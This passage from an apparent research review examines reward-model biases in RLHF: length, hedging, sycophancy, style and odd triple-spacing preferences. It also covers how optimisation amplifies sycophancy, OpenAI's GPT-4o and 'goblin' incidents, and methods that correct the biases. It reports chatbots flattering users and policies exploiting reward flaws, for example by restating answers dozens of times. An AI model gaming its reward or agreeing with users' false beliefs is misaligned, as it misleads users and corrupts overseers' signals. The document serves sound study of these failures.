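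Other experiments suggest that the effect also depends on the task and the training method. Researchers compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns from single answers marked good or bad. They tested mathematical reasoning, instruction-following under constraints and answering questions about documents, with the level of spuriousness in the training data set at 10% or 90%. The higher level often, but not always, reduced performance. DPO and KTO were relatively robust in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex tasks with a lot of context. The theorem is compatible with these results because it shows only that a weight is nonzero, not that it is large or that a test will detect it.

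### Why more data of the same kind leaves the error

More training data brings a reward model closer to the one that unlimited data would produce, but that model may itself rely on length. In the first example, the estimated length weight converges to 0.08 as data grows, and its standard error is about 0.024 with 10,000 pairs and 0.0024 with a million.

Moya and colleagues express this by splitting the error on new data into two parts. Let J be the average log-likelihood of the correct choices under the conditions where developers deploy the model. Let θ_best be the weights that maximize J, θ_train the weights that unlimited training data would give, and θ_n the weights learned from n pairs. Then

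J(θ_best) − J(θ_n) = [J(θ_best) − J(θ_train)] + [J(θ_train) − J(θ_n)]

The first bracket is the error from the shift between training and deployment, and it does not contain n. The second bracket is estimation error. Under the paper's assumptions, its upper bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, apart from a small contribution from regularization.

If quality differences keep the same mean, the change in J between the training data and the new data is approximately

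(β/2) × spurious weights · (new spurious means − old spurious means)

In the first example, the average margin in favour of the chosen answer is 0.030, of which length and formatting contribute 0.007. Relying on these features does no harm by this measure if their mean differences stay the same. If those differences drop to zero, the margin falls to 0.023. If they reverse, the margin falls to 0.016, about half its original size, and J falls by about 0.007.

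In the quality-only example, the limiting weight on length is zero, so more data removes any reliance on length that arose by chance. With noisy quality, extra pairs do not help, because the model's measure of quality is just as noisy in each new pair. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* states in its summary for the ICML machine-learning conference that more data does not fix the problem unless the structure of the supervision changes. This is true when the limiting weight is nonzero, but the size of a dataset does not show whether it is.

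Changing the structure of the training data means adding pairs in which quality and the spurious feature do not vary together. Moya and colleagues propose pairs of equally good answers with randomly assigned winners, and *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) chooses among such pairs by their estimated effect on spurious reliance. Without such pairs, the reward model's reliance on the feature can stay hidden while new answers resemble the training data. Policy training makes answers less like that data, because it pushes the policy toward longer answers whenever the reward model gives length positive weight.

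## What current reward models respond to, and how optimisation enlarges it

Some of the strongest current reward models penalise long answers. *One Bias After Another* reports tests of five publicly available reward models, and only the oldest had the familiar preference for longer answers. OpenAssistant, an open-source project, released that model in 2023 and built it on DeBERTa, a small language model. Three of the others belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and the fourth comes from the research institute AllenAI. Skywork-Llama-8B ranked first on RewardBench 2, which measures how often reward models pick the better answer, and the paper describes the other newer models as close to the state of the art.

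### Length bias in both directions

The length test uses GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, because their solutions can get longer without becoming wrong. The researchers had a small chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempt each problem 100 times, then drew one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The chatbot also rewrote the correct solution to be much more verbose, averaging 477 words. Each reward model then compared the incorrect solution with the concise correct one and with the verbose correct one. A model unaffected by length would pick the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

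| Reward model | Picks the concise correct solution | Picks the verbose correct solution | Drop when the correct answer is hedged | Sides with a user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
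| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

DeBERTa performed at chance when the solutions were about the same length, so its 84% accuracy when the correct solution was verbose reflects a preference for length rather than mathematical skill. The four newer models' accuracy fell by 7.5 to 25 points in that case. AllenAI's model barely distinguished long correct solutions from short wrong ones.

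A reward model may reasonably score a padded but correct solution below a concise one, but not below a wrong one. Some of the drop could come from mistakes the small chatbot made while rewriting, though DeBERTa's result shows that length alone can change a score substantially.

The developers of the newer models curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the paper suggests that this curation left the models with a preference for short ones. A developer who checked only whether a model still favoured long answers would think the problem was solved. Training a policy on the model's scores could then favour short wrong answers over long correct ones. This is closer to overcorrection than to bias substitution, because the model still relies on length, but in the opposite direction.

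The evidence that curation caused the reversal is circumstantial. Nobody tested the same model before and after curation, DeBERTa differs from the others in size, architecture and data, and three of the four newer models share a training pipeline. The reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, trained on the earlier Skywork collection, favoured padded answers, which is consistent with curation being the cause, but those answers were not maths solutions.

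The sign of the length bias also depends on how one measures it. Across all the answers in RewardBench 2, score and length correlate positively for all five models, from 0.27 to 0.61, but this mixes different prompts, and good answers to some prompts are longer. Comparing 64 answers to the same prompt is closer to actual use. The average correlation for the newer models is then between −0.02 and +0.03 on GSM8K and between −0.06 and +0.13 on AlpacaEval's general instructions. Their scores hardly vary with ordinary differences in length, and the penalty appears when a solution is nearly three times as long as the one it is compared with.

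### Hedging, agreement, position and style

To test for a bias against uncertainty, the researchers took questions from four benchmarks and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some of the answers. They argue that a reward model able to answer the question should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. When only the correct answer was hedged, the rate at which the models ranked it above a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one 26.5% of the time.

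Confidence is a partly informative feature. Readers benefit from a plain statement when the answer is right and a warning when it is wrong, so no fixed weight on confidence can be correct. Skywork-Llama-8B came close to applying a fixed weight. On maths questions, it always scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version, whether or not it had ranked the correct answer first. A second test labelled answers as "low", "medium" or "high" confidence and measured how well the label a model scored highest correlated with whether the model was right. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model and about zero for DeBERTa.

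The sycophancy test used only questions on which a reward model ranked the right answer first when the user expressed no opinion, then added a suggestion from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. If agreement were the only effect, accuracy would have stayed at 100% when the user suggested the right answer, but it fell to 89% for Skywork-Llama-8B and 60% for DeBERTa, so the extra sentence also disturbed the scores in other ways. AllenAI's model is the clearest case of rewarding agreement itself, since it favoured 99.6% of right suggestions and 58% of wrong ones.

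The order of options in the question mattered too. DeBERTa did better when the correct option came last, and the newer models generally did better when it came first. For Skywork-Llama-8B the difference was 24 points on maths questions that listed the options in a sentence, but only 2 points on MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge.

The last test concerns writing style. For 4,800 chatbot answers, the researchers calculated how probable each answer was under one language model compared with the median of nine others. A high value means that the answer resembles that model's writing. The average strength of the correlation with reward was only about 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text resembling the output of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Even 0.37 corresponds to about 14% of the variance in reward ranks. The test did not control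 for quality, so Qwen-like answers may have scored well partly because they were better. Skywork-Llama-8B was built from Llama 3.1 8B, yet its scores correlated more strongly with resemblance to Qwen's style (0.25) than to Llama 3.1's (0.19), so reward models do not simply favour the style of the model they were built from.

### Searching for biases nobody has named

All of those tests start with a suspected bias. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had language models propose the biases to test, and ran the search on Skywork-Llama-8B.

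Their definition of a bias compares the reward model with a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. As in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a language model rewrites each answer with and without the candidate feature. The bias strength is the reward model's average score with the feature minus its average score without it. The feature counts as a bias if its strength is above zero and the judge prefers the version with the feature in fewer than half of the comparisons.

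To start the search, a language model read sampled answers and their scores, then proposed features that were more common in the high-scoring answers. The researchers did not tell it that they were looking for biases, so that it would not just list the well-known ones. They measured each proposed feature, kept those that best combined a high reward with a low win rate from the judge, asked for variations on them, and repeated the process. The remaining features then had to show the same pattern on new prompts, with three different models doing the rewriting.

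The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates, all from 7 of those topics. Ten passed a final test on unseen prompts. The oddest was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about political events and figures. It began as a candidate about spelling mistakes, which the reward model penalised by 0.40. Variations led to repeated words (−0.76), extra spacing (+0.91) and finally triple spaces (+0.41), which the judge almost never preferred. A list written in advance would probably have missed this feature, and the first round of proposals did not include it.

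Another candidate spurious feature, found on questions about events that never happened, was a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues then tested invented details in general. Adding them raised the reward score by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the version with the invented details in only 16% of pairs.

Some biases depend on the topic, so an average over all prompts can hide them. On a broad mix of prompts, Skywork-Llama-8B favoured only one of seven formatting features, bold type, but when users asked for how-to guides it also strongly favoured lists.

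The search discards any feature that both the reward model and the judge favour, so it cannot detect a bias they share. Model judges do have biases, such as favouring Markdown. Wang and colleagues also tested the search by planting artificial biases and checking whether the first round proposed them. They found it less effective for features that appear in nearly all or almost none of the sampled answers.

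*RewardExplainer* (2026) applies another automated method to 50 pairs of answers scored by a different reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. Its six suspected mechanisms include redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and quantified uncertainty. Stating doubt as a number may raise scores in this model, whereas a vague "I'm not sure" lowered them in the five models tested for hedging.

### When a gap in scores changes behaviour

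A bias in the reward model may not reach the policy, because the optimal policy only reweights answers that the reference policy could already give. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the text they found is very unlike anything a policy would write. At β = 0.1, a reward lead of 0.41 multiplies the odds of a triple-spaced answer by about 60, so odds of one in a billion would rise only to about 60 in a billion. A bias towards agreeing with the user is more likely to reach the policy, because chatbots already tend to agree with users.

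Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when policy training makes it more common. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the share of the reference policy's answers that agree with it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers and m₀ the same average over the others. Then the optimal policy agrees with probability

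p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Agreement therefore rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the KL penalty is strong, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so agreement rises if agreeing answers have the higher mean reward. The change is then roughly p(1 − p) times the gap in mean reward, divided by β.

If the starting policy agrees with the false belief 20% of the time and every agreeing answer scores 0.2 higher than every correction, the optimal policy agrees 23% of the time at β = 1 and 65% at β = 0.1. Because of the factor p(1 − p), weak optimisation adds little agreement to a policy that almost never agrees to begin with.

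When optimisation is strong, training can increase a behaviour even if its average reward is lower than the alternative's. Suppose every correction scores 1, while agreeing answers score 0 except for one in twenty, which scores 5. The mean reward for agreement is only 0.25, so a developer comparing averages would expect training to reduce it. At β = 5, agreement does fall, from 20% to 18%. At β = 1, where optimisation is stronger, the few high-scoring answers dominate m₁ and agreement rises from 20% to 43%. Shapira and colleagues prove that stronger optimisation can turn a decrease into an increase in this way.

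They also prove a matching result for best-of-N selection. In the same example, 1% of all answers agree and have the top score. With two draws, the selected answer agrees 6% of the time, because corrections outrank most of the agreeing answers. With 64 draws, there is a good chance that at least one has the top score, and agreement reaches 47%. A test with a small N can therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

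The gap in reward between agreeing and corrective answers comes from how raters judge pairs containing one of each. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, the gap in mean reward equals the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. This average can be negative even when raters choose the agreeing answer more often than not. For example, raters might favour agreement 60% to 40% in nine tenths of the pairs and reject it 98% to 2% in the rest, perhaps because agreeing would be dangerous. They would then choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds would be about −0.02.

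Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. They used factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure") or challenged the chatbot's answer and asked whether it was sure. They instructed a chatbot to write 64 agreeing and 64 corrective answers to each prompt, then scored them all with three open reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

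They then split the prompts by the sign of this gap and ran best-of-N selection on ordinary answers from another chatbot. As N grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often where the gap was positive and less often where it was negative.

The same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers, so some link between the two was inevitable. But the experiment also showed that the average gap, measured on answers written to order, predicted the direction for ordinary answers and for stronger selection. It is weaker evidence that reward models favour agreement itself, because the instruction to support the user probably also made the answers warmer and more assertive in tone. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment. The reward models were also older open ones.

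A positive gap on 30% to 40% of prompts does not mean that training increases sycophancy overall. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, and the net effect depends on the size of the shifts in each group. Shapira and colleagues found that a chatbot trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm) was more sycophantic than the version it started from, but comparing two checkpoints cannot show that the gap caused the increase.

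### How much of the reward gain was length

Earlier work had already measured how much of a policy's improvement came from length alone. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three preference datasets. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT (long answers to general questions), from 203 to 257 on Stack (technical questions), and from 59 to 94 on RLCD (dialogues).

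*A Long Way to Go* sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin, which excluded any gain from a shift to longer bins. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02, or 2% of that, within bins. The within-bin share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers started close to the length limit and had little room to grow. The 2% estimate is uncertain because few of the trained policy's WebGPT answers were as short as the original ones. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

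Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. A panel of model judges chose the resulting policy's answers over the starting policy's 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. The figures were 64% and 63% on RLCD, and 59% and 58% on Stack.

A preference for longer answers among the judges cannot fully explain the win rates of length-only training. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy produced longer text on WebGPT and RLCD than the length reward did, but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Removing the KL penalty from length-only training also lowered its win rates on these datasets, to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty kept the policy from reaching the target length by repeating itself, so it had to write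 more descriptive answers instead.

The reward models were largely responsible for the growth in answer length. On WebGPT, reward score and length had a correlation of 0.72. Balancing the training pairs by length reduced the correlation to −0.13, but accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, where chance is 50%. Apparently, most of what that reward model had learned about people's choices was length. Adding a stronger KL penalty or a length penalty to PPO limited the growth, but answers were still longer than before training in every run that worked.

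These models are old, and the newer ones in *One Bias After Another* have much weaker correlations with length. The within-bin comparison is still useful for any measurable feature.

### Two cases at OpenAI

OpenAI has publicly linked unwanted chatbot habits to reward signals in two cases. In late April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, attributed the behaviour to an excessive focus on short-term feedback.

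OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The company trains on several weighted reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

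Changing the weights on two reward signals can reverse the policy's incentive even if neither signal changes. For example, if the primary signal scores agreement 0.3 below correction and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 above, agreement scores 0.14 lower overall with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but 0.10 higher with equal weights. These numbers are hypothetical, as OpenAI published no such figures. Several changes went in together, so OpenAI's account does not isolate the thumbs data as the cause. The failure also isn't a case of bias substitution, since the company was not trying to correct another bias.

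With thumbs ratings, the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that such data make reward models more sycophantic than ratings from independent labellers would, because users with a mistaken belief tend to reward answers that share it.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but such trials count thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so they could easily share the bias of the new reward signal. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

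The second case is better documented. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, as the model began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. Much of this came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

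The Nerdy personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explains part of the pattern. But OpenAI also compared training outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward signal meant to encourage that style tended to score outputs with those words higher. This is more direct evidence than the company gave about GPT-4o because it comes from the scores themselves, though it does not show how large the advantage was.

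OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Mentions of goblins still rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions, though from a lower starting level. OpenAI attributes the spread to transfer within training, and describes a loop in which the model's own outputs, including some that mentioned goblins, became examples for later fine-tuning. It found many examples that mentioned goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

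In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model not to mention creatures.

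## Corrections made to a trained reward model

Developers often use a reward model that someone else trained, and retraining it takes data and computing time. If the model relies too much on length or formatting, they can, instead of retraining it, adjust its scores or change the internal activations it uses to compute them. The simplest adjustment subtracts a fixed amount from the score for every character in the response.

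### A fixed penalty on length

corrected score = r(x, y) − λ · length(y)

A length penalty needs only the reward model's score, the answer's length and a number λ that the developer picks. It subtracts λ times the length from the score. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) tried a length penalty when filtering training data, and later comparisons took their setting of 0.001 points per character from it. Suppose a correct answer of 400 characters scores 2.0 and a padded one of 1,400 characters scores 2.6. At that setting, the penalties are 0.4 and 1.4, which reduce the scores to 1.6 and 1.2, so the short answer now scores higher. If the extra thousand characters had been instructions the user needed, the penalty would be the same and the worse answer would score higher.

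A suitable λ also depends on the scale of the scores. If the reward model had given scores of 4.0 and 5.2, the same penalty would leave 3.6 and 3.8, and the padded answer would still score higher. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) applied one λ to many reward models. For Eurus-RM-7b, whose scores spread over hundreds of points, the correlation between score and length was 0.31 both before and after the penalty. For Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, it went from almost zero (−0.04) to −0.30, so the penalty introduced a preference for short answers. Lamparth and colleagues used the same formula, with length in tokens, in the training runs where they observed bias substitution.

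### Subtracting the average score at each length

Huang and colleagues' own method estimates the penalty from the scores. It assumes that each score is the sum of a calibrated reward and a bias that depends only on length. If real quality does not vary with length on average, any trend in the average score as answers get longer must come from that bias.

The input is a batch of scored answers, with no labels saying which are good. For each answer, the method takes the part of the batch closest to it in length and fits a straight line of score against length. An answer whose length differs by d gets a weight of (1 − (d/D)³)³, where D is the difference at the edge of the neighbourhood, so the closest answers count most. The method then refits the line several times, giving less weight to answers with unusual scores. The height of the line at the answer's own length is the expected score r̂,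 and the output is

corrected score = r(x, y) − r̂(length(y))

If answers of 400 characters score 1.5 on average and answers of 1,400 characters score 2.4, subtracting those averages leaves the two answers in the example with 0.5 and 0.2. The short answer again scores higher, and it still would if every score doubled, because the averages would double too. Huang and colleagues calibrated 300,000 scores this way in 30 seconds on a single CPU.

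They tested the regression on 33 reward models using RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. The average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02 with the regression and to 0.21 with the fixed penalty. The benchmark score rose by an average of 2.93 points with the regression, with individual changes from −1.0 to +9.0, and by 2.18 points with the fixed penalty. The paper's headline gain of 3.11 points comes from applying the penalty first and then the regression.

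Part of this gain comes from the benchmark. The shorter answer is the correct one in 60% of RewardBench pairs, and in about 90% of those in its "Chat Hard" subset, so a correction that marks down long answers has an advantage. Huang and colleagues also tried multiplying r̂ by a constant before subtracting it. They scored highest on the benchmark with a constant of 1.4, which removes 40% more than the whole estimated effect of length.

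The tests on trained policies avoid that problem but have another. Huang and colleagues used reward models to choose the answer pairs for DPO, a setup that Shinoda and colleagues later adopted. They measured the length-controlled win rate, which is how often a GPT-4 model prefers the policy's answers to a reference chatbot's, adjusted statistically to remove the estimated effect of length. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy and FsfairX as the reward model, this rate was 41.8% with the original scores, 50.0% with the fixed penalty and 51.4% with calibration. The policy's answers averaged 1,967 characters before DPO, 2,404 after DPO with the original scores and 1,867 after DPO with calibration. Calibration raised the win rate by 7 to 10 points in all four combinations of policy and reward model.

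Shinoda and colleagues also reported the unadjusted win rate, which fell from 49.7% to 47.1% with calibration, while the length-controlled rate rose from 37.8% to 43.1% for the same policy and reward model. The unadjusted rate may be lower when a policy drops padding that the judge liked, and the length adjustment may hide a loss of useful text. Neither rate shows whether the policy stopped writing padding or useful text.

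The same regression works for any feature a program can count. When Huang and colleagues applied it to the number of headers, lists and bold passages, RewardBench scores rose by 1.86 points. Correcting for length and formatting together raised scores by 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that the two features may be correlated, and the method does not account for that correlation.

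### Removing a direction from the activations

*One Bias After Another* presents a correction that works inside the reward model. The model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, the activation vector h, which its last layer turns into the score. The researchers look for a direction in the space of these vectors that corresponds to the bias, then remove it from h.

To find the length direction, they collect h for verbose correct solutions to maths problems and for concise correct solutions to the same problems. They subtract the average of the concise group from the average of the verbose group and scale the result to length one, which gives p. For any new answer, p·h measures how far its activations point in that direction, and the correction is

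h_corrected = h − (p·h)p

The last layer then computes the score from h_corrected. Suppose h had only two coordinates, the first along the length direction p, and the last layer weighted them by 0.4 and 0.5. A padded answer with h = (4, 2) scores 2.6, and a short one with h = (1, 3.2) scores 2.0. Setting the first coordinate to zero changes the scores to 1.0 and 1.6. When the last layer is linear, the method subtracts (p·h) times the layer's weight on p from the score. This is a length penalty that uses the model's representation of verbosity instead of the character count, and the model's weight instead of λ. If the model penalises verbosity, the weight is negative and the correction raises the scores of verbose answers.

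This matters for the newer reward models, which tend to give long solutions lower scores. The table's length columns show how much accuracy a model loses when the correct solution is verbose instead of concise, and the hedging columns show how much it loses when the correct answer opens with an expression of doubt. All figures are in percentage points, and zero is ideal.

| Reward model | Length, before | Length, after | Hedging, before | Hedging, after |
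|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | −34.2 | −0.8 | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 11.8 | 3.0 | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13.9 | 3.1 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 25.0 | 6.4 | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.5 | 5.5 | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The length gap shrank for every model, though only slightly for Skywork-Llama-8B. DeBERTa's accuracy with verbose correct solutions fell from 84% to 47%, about chance, once it could no longer rely on length.

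For hedging, the direction comes from pairs that differ only in whether the answer opens with "I'm not entirely sure". The corrected models remained sensitive to hedging. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B went from always preferring the plain version to preferring it 60% of the time when it had identified the right answer and 51% of the time when it had not. The difference is small, but it is appropriate for the model to penalise hedging less when it has not identified the right answer.

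The method can remove too much, as the test with "low", "medium" and "high" confidence labels shows. When the researchers deleted the directions for all three labels, the correlation between the favoured label and being right rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. It fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which had been using the labels appropriately. Deleting only half of each projection left that model's correlation at 0.35.

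Corrections for the order of options had mixed results. Using one direction for each of the positions A to D reduced the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions on maths questions from 27.7 points to 4.3. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it barely changed, from 7.6 to 7.7. When the question listed its options in a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's 24-point advantage for a correct option in first place fell only to 19 points.

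#### Agreement and model style

This method did not fix sycophancy. The researchers built a direction from answers that agreed or disagreed with a user's suggestion, then deleted that direction. On BigBench, a collection of reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B then accepted wrong suggestions 16% of the time, down from 37%. But when the model had been wrong and the user was right, it accepted the correction only 17% of the time, down from 57%. AllenAI's model got worse in both respects on maths questions, accepting wrong suggestions more often (89%, up from 76%) and correct ones less often (28%, down from 96%).

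The likely reason is that agreeing with a right suggestion and agreeing with a wrong one produce similar activations. Linear classifiers trained to tell them apart scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. By contrast, the length classifier for AllenAI's model scored 0.996 before the researchers deleted a single direction and 0.509 afterward.

*One Bias After Another* also counts the preference for particular chatbots' writing styles as too complex for this correction, but on thinner evidence. Classifiers detected style only moderately well (0.66 to 0.85), and deleting one direction lowered this to between 0.53 and 0.62, much as it did for length. The researchers infer from the way style mixes with content that a projection would fail, but they report no corrected scores for style.

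#### Beyond the maths problems

A direction built from maths solutions may not work for other kinds of answers. On RewardBench 2, the length correction reduced DeBERTa's correlation between score and length from 0.611 to 0.067, but raised that of AllenAI's model from 0.369 to 0.441. The researchers regard small increases in the newer models as intended, because these models had been penalising verbosity. But AllenAI's model already scored longer answers higher on this benchmark, and the correction strengthened that tendency. The rise alone doesn't prove harm, because some of the correlation may reflect real differences in quality, but the model's accuracy also fell, from 79.8% to 77.9%.

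Average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers tested whether the loss was smaller than five points and concluded that it was. Five points is roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard, so a model could drop several places after a correction and still pass this test.

They also tried best-of-N selection with 64 answers per maths problem, which raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved by 3.6 points, while the other four reward models changed by at most 0.2 points. Lamparth and colleagues later re-evaluated the projection and Huang and colleagues' calibration under best-of-N selection, and found that each made the selected answers worse for at least one reward model.

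### Resetting individual neurons

Shinoda and colleagues developed CIRM (Causal Intervention for Reward Models), which corrects for five features at once: length, the number of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold markers, and the share of the answer's words that also appear in the prompt. They ran 500 examples from RewardBench through the reward model and measured how strongly each neuron's activation correlated with each feature. They selected the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations and recorded each one's median activation. When the corrected model scores a new answer, it holds those neurons at their medians.

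This correction is meant to estimate how two answers would compare if they had the same length and formatting. Since the selected neurons have the same values for both answers, they cannot contribute to the difference in score. This works only if those neurons encode the bias and little else. A neuron that correlates with length may also respond to thoroughness, and other neurons may also encode length.

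Shinoda and colleagues ran a search over the same 500 examples to choose how many neurons to reset for each feature. They settled on 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and 0.085% of those in FsfairX. They acknowledge that tuning on such a small set risks overfitting.

On the rest of RewardBench, CIRM raised FsfairX's accuracy only from 86.7% to 86.8%, while calibration raised it to 90.1%. On RM-Bench, calibration raised FsfairX's accuracy from 50% to 80% on Hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, but lowered it from 88% to 60% on Easy pairs, where the correct answer does. The overall score hardly changed, so calibration had replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones. Calibration's regression pools answers to different prompts, so its estimate of the effect of length may include differences between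 prompts. CIRM left FsfairX at 89% on Easy pairs and 49% on Hard pairs, which avoided calibration's loss on Easy pairs but left the original bias almost intact.

CIRM's effect on the other features was uneven. It lowered both reward models' accuracy by about one point on RewardBench pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs. In the preference data that FsfairX labelled for DPO, the chosen answer was the longer one in 63% of pairs with or without CIRM. The fixed penalty and calibration reduced that to 41% and 42%, so the chosen answer was usually the shorter one.

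Policies trained with CIRM labels did somewhat better in most comparisons. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with labels from FsfairX, CIRM raised its unadjusted win rate from 49.7% to 51.2% and its length-controlled rate from 37.8% to 39.5%. Shinoda and colleagues stress that these results match those of a policy trained on labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which reached 49.6% and 40.6%. But the policy trained on uncorrected FsfairX labels had already matched the unadjusted rate.

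Their count of features in the trained policies' answers shows a case where correcting for length may have increased another bias. When GRM supplied the labels for Gemma-2-9B, the policy used 0.50 exclamation marks per answer with the original scores, 0.66 with the fixed penalty, 0.62 with calibration and 0.49 with CIRM. The increase could be noise, because it did not occur with FsfairX and the answers came from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions.

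### When the trend contains quality

Lamparth and colleagues describe a general form that covers most of these methods. Choose some audit data, estimate the reward model's reliance g on a feature φ, and subtract it:

corrected score = r(x, y) − g · φ(x, y)

The fixed penalty uses a g chosen by hand, calibration replaces g · φ with a curve, and the projection measures φ inside the network. CIRM doesn't subtract a term, but it also uses correlations in chosen data to decide what to cancel. None of these procedures can determine from the scores alone why longer answers score higher. Suppose an extra thousand characters adds 0.5 points of real quality on average, and the reward model adds 0.9. The bias is 0.4, but a correction based on a regression of score on length removes the full 0.9. This overcorrection takes away credit that thorough answers deserve.

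Lamparth and colleagues distinguish this from subtracting too much, which a smaller coefficient can fix. Huang and colleagues note that their assumption would fail if every prompt asked for the most concise content possible, because length would then affect the true reward. They suggest adjusting the constant in front of r̂, but to set it, a developer has to know how much length should affect the reward.

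Correctness labels make it possible to measure how much of a length trend reflects real differences in accuracy. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a network that predicts whether an attempt at a maths problem will succeed, and used its prediction as the reward. The network learned from checked answers instead of human preferences, but it has the same problem with length. Across 16,384 attempts, the average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth to 0.13 for those that reached the length limit. Accuracy fell similarly, from 0.92 to 0.14, so subtracting the average score at each length would have removed a large amount of accurate information.

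Li and colleagues instead estimated the trend separately for correct and incorrect attempts. Among correct attempts that finished within the limit, the score still fell from 0.92 to 0.61 as length grew, and that decline is bias. Subtracting each group's trend preserves the score gap between correct and incorrect attempts, but it requires correctness labels and was inexact. Afterwards, the score correlated with length at −0.26 among correct attempts and +0.22 among incorrect ones.

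Policies trained on the reward model exploited its remaining biases. With the uncorrected score as the reward, answers became 35% shorter, and accuracy on problems from a 2026 mathematics competition fell from 21.2% to 17.1%. With a full correction, answers became 34% longer, and accuracy rose to 29.2% before dropping to 16.2%. By then the policy stated its answer about 68 times per response, up from about twice. Length stayed roughly stable only when Li and colleagues converted the corrected score to pass or fail, so that a policy gained nothing by scoring further above the threshold. Accuracy in the pass-or-fail runs never reached 29.2%.

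## Corrections made through the training data and the training objective

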